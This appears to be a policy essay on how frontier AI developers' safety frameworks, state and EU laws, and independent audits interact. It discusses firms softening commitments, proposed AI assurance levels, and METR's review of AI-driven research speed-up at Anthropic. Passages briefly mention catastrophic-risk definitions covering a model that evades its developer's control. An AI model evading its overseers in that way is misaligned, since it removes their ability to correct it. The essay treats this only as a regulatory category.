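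Precise wording may have other drawbacks that matter more. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a firm that documents its systems' weaknesses shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where to find them, while a competitor that discloses little avoids that risk. The careful firm also gains little trust, because nobody has verified its disclosures. They wrote the paper for the Digital Trust Council and propose independent certification as the remedy, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

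Raising the fine would make companies more careful to keep their promises but also more reluctant to make them. If the fine were 3% of turnover, a company with $10 billion in sales would owe $300 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to remove a firm promise than a smaller fine would. Large fines therefore work best where the law prescribes framework contents that a company can't weaken.

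California's SB 53 only partly constrains the content of a company's framework. A framework that left out internal use would break the law, but a company could probably satisfy the rule on thresholds by describing its approach without giving a number. The EU Code leaves less room for this because it requires measurable tiers, although the developer still chooses where to set them. Some of SB 53's duties apply however a company words its framework. For example, the company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and justify any material change to the framework.

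### Frameworks revised since the laws passed

If companies respond to this incentive, their frameworks should cover more subjects and make fewer firm promises. Revisions up to July 2026 broadly fit that pattern, but their timing makes it hard to attribute them to the law. xAI softened its wording in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, though it could have anticipated the law.

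Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave reasons other than the law and had already put its legal duties in a document separate from its voluntary policy. Anthropic could still be fined over the voluntary policy, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

There is slightly better evidence that the laws have led companies to cover more risks in their frameworks. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta added provisions on losing control of AI, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. But Meta may have added them because its models had become more capable. A better test would compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue line, before and after the law took effect. With only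 about a dozen published frameworks, there may be too few companies near the line for this.

SB 53's rule on justifications should at least improve the record of why companies change their frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for their 2025 changes. Any company the law covers now has to give reasons, though the law doesn't require them to be good.

### Four levels of assurance

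Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor will check whether a developer meets its obligations, many of which come from a framework the developer wrote. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate. That is a real improvement, but the evidence is still mostly about process, and a vague framework gives the auditor less to check.

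Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something more ambitious. Their auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Because audits differ so much in depth, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and evidence | What auditors can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
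| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | More about risks across the company, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditors | That there is no deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

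The evidence could include a model's internal workings, records of how the company trained it and divided its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, some auditors might read sensitive files only on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share.

The levels, like a scope statement, would help relying parties who read them. A buyer who learns only that a developer "passed an audit" could mistake AAL-1 for AAL-4, just as buyers once treated SAS 70 reports as proof of security.

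Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a checklist exercise. Their main safeguard is to let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem, instead of only confirming that the company ran the tests it had selected. That makes it harder for a company to prepare only for the questions it expects. Unlike with a certificate valid for three years, auditors would also state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

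They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much like the American regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, such as METR and AIUC, and would probably gain from more auditing. But the proposal would also restrict auditors, which suggests that it isn't simply self-interested.

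Governments can also license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check developers. Connecticut's 2026 pilot concerns IVOs, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use them nationally. The bill would require each very large developer to retain an IVO for continuing assessment, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk reduction, so a developer couldn't pass merely by following a weak framework. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, complying with the federal audit rules could replace Illinois's audit if the state considers those rules at least as strict as its own.

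### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Deeper access allowed METR to study in the autumn of 2026 whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

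That is about 140 working days on one question. By comparison, the ISO/IEC 42001 table starts at 16 auditor-days for the whole management system of a company with 86 to 125 people in scope and several roles. But METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to do so.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One source of evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks:

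| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain in their own work at about 12 times. A company that relied on such polls could badly misjudge its own progress, so the outside analysis was useful even to Anthropic.

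METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, so readers outside the company can't check it. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers which findings depended on redacted material. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

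Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. The redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The later assessment concerned how fast a company can improve its models, which is information competitors would pay for.

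The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, so the disagreement was about how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

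METR could make that criticism because Anthropic's threshold, unlike Google DeepMind's revised one, contained a number. Avoiding such criticism is a reason for a company to leave the number out.

An earlier review went worse for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. An ISO auditor might have accepted the survey as a record that Anthropic had assessed the risk, but METR assessed whether the survey was good evidence.

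METR's independence has limits too. It depends on companies for access rather than for fees, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### What would keep the audits strict

Website certificates stayed strict largely because browsers could reject bad ones and had an incentive to do so. Under SB 53, a state attorney general can sue a developer over its framework but cannot keep its model off the market. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This power is the closest to a browser's, though rejecting a popular model would be much more disruptive than rejecting one website's certificate.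 Brundage and colleagues would give government buyers a similar power by writing audit requirements into public contracts.

The clearest strength of the licensing and accreditation proposals is that they penalize auditors, who could lose the right to work and not just a client. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, so even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer can hire someone else the following year. Of the proposals here, only Brundage and colleagues' comes close to the changes that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, and it doesn't settle how auditors would be paid.

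A full audit that covered ten subjects as deeply as METR covered one would take about 1,400 working days. At an invented price of $3,000 a day, it would cost roughly $4 million. That is under 1% of revenue for the smallest company the laws cover, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. But it is about four times the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy a deep audit if a cheaper one will satisfy the law.

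There are too few auditors. Ten companies buying such an audit each year would need about 60 full-time specialists. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The law will create the demand all at once, so if the field doesn't build that expertise in time, Illinois could get rushed audits like those that accountants describe in SOC 2.

Secrecy is harder to overcome with money. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious objection if faster progress is the danger. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would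 publish their evidence where that is safe and otherwise show it to reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could not use it to support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

A regulator could adopt the same rule. METR's assessment would then count as qualified support, because outsiders examined the evidence even though the public could not. A developer's statement that its model was below a threshold would count for much less if no outsider had examined the evidence for it.

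Laws and audits may not keep pace with AI development. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by computing power, so it could miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. The law states that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but these take effect only if legislators adopt them. Yearly audits may also be too slow. If a company revises its policy as often as Anthropic does, an auditor could finish checking one version after the company has replaced it.
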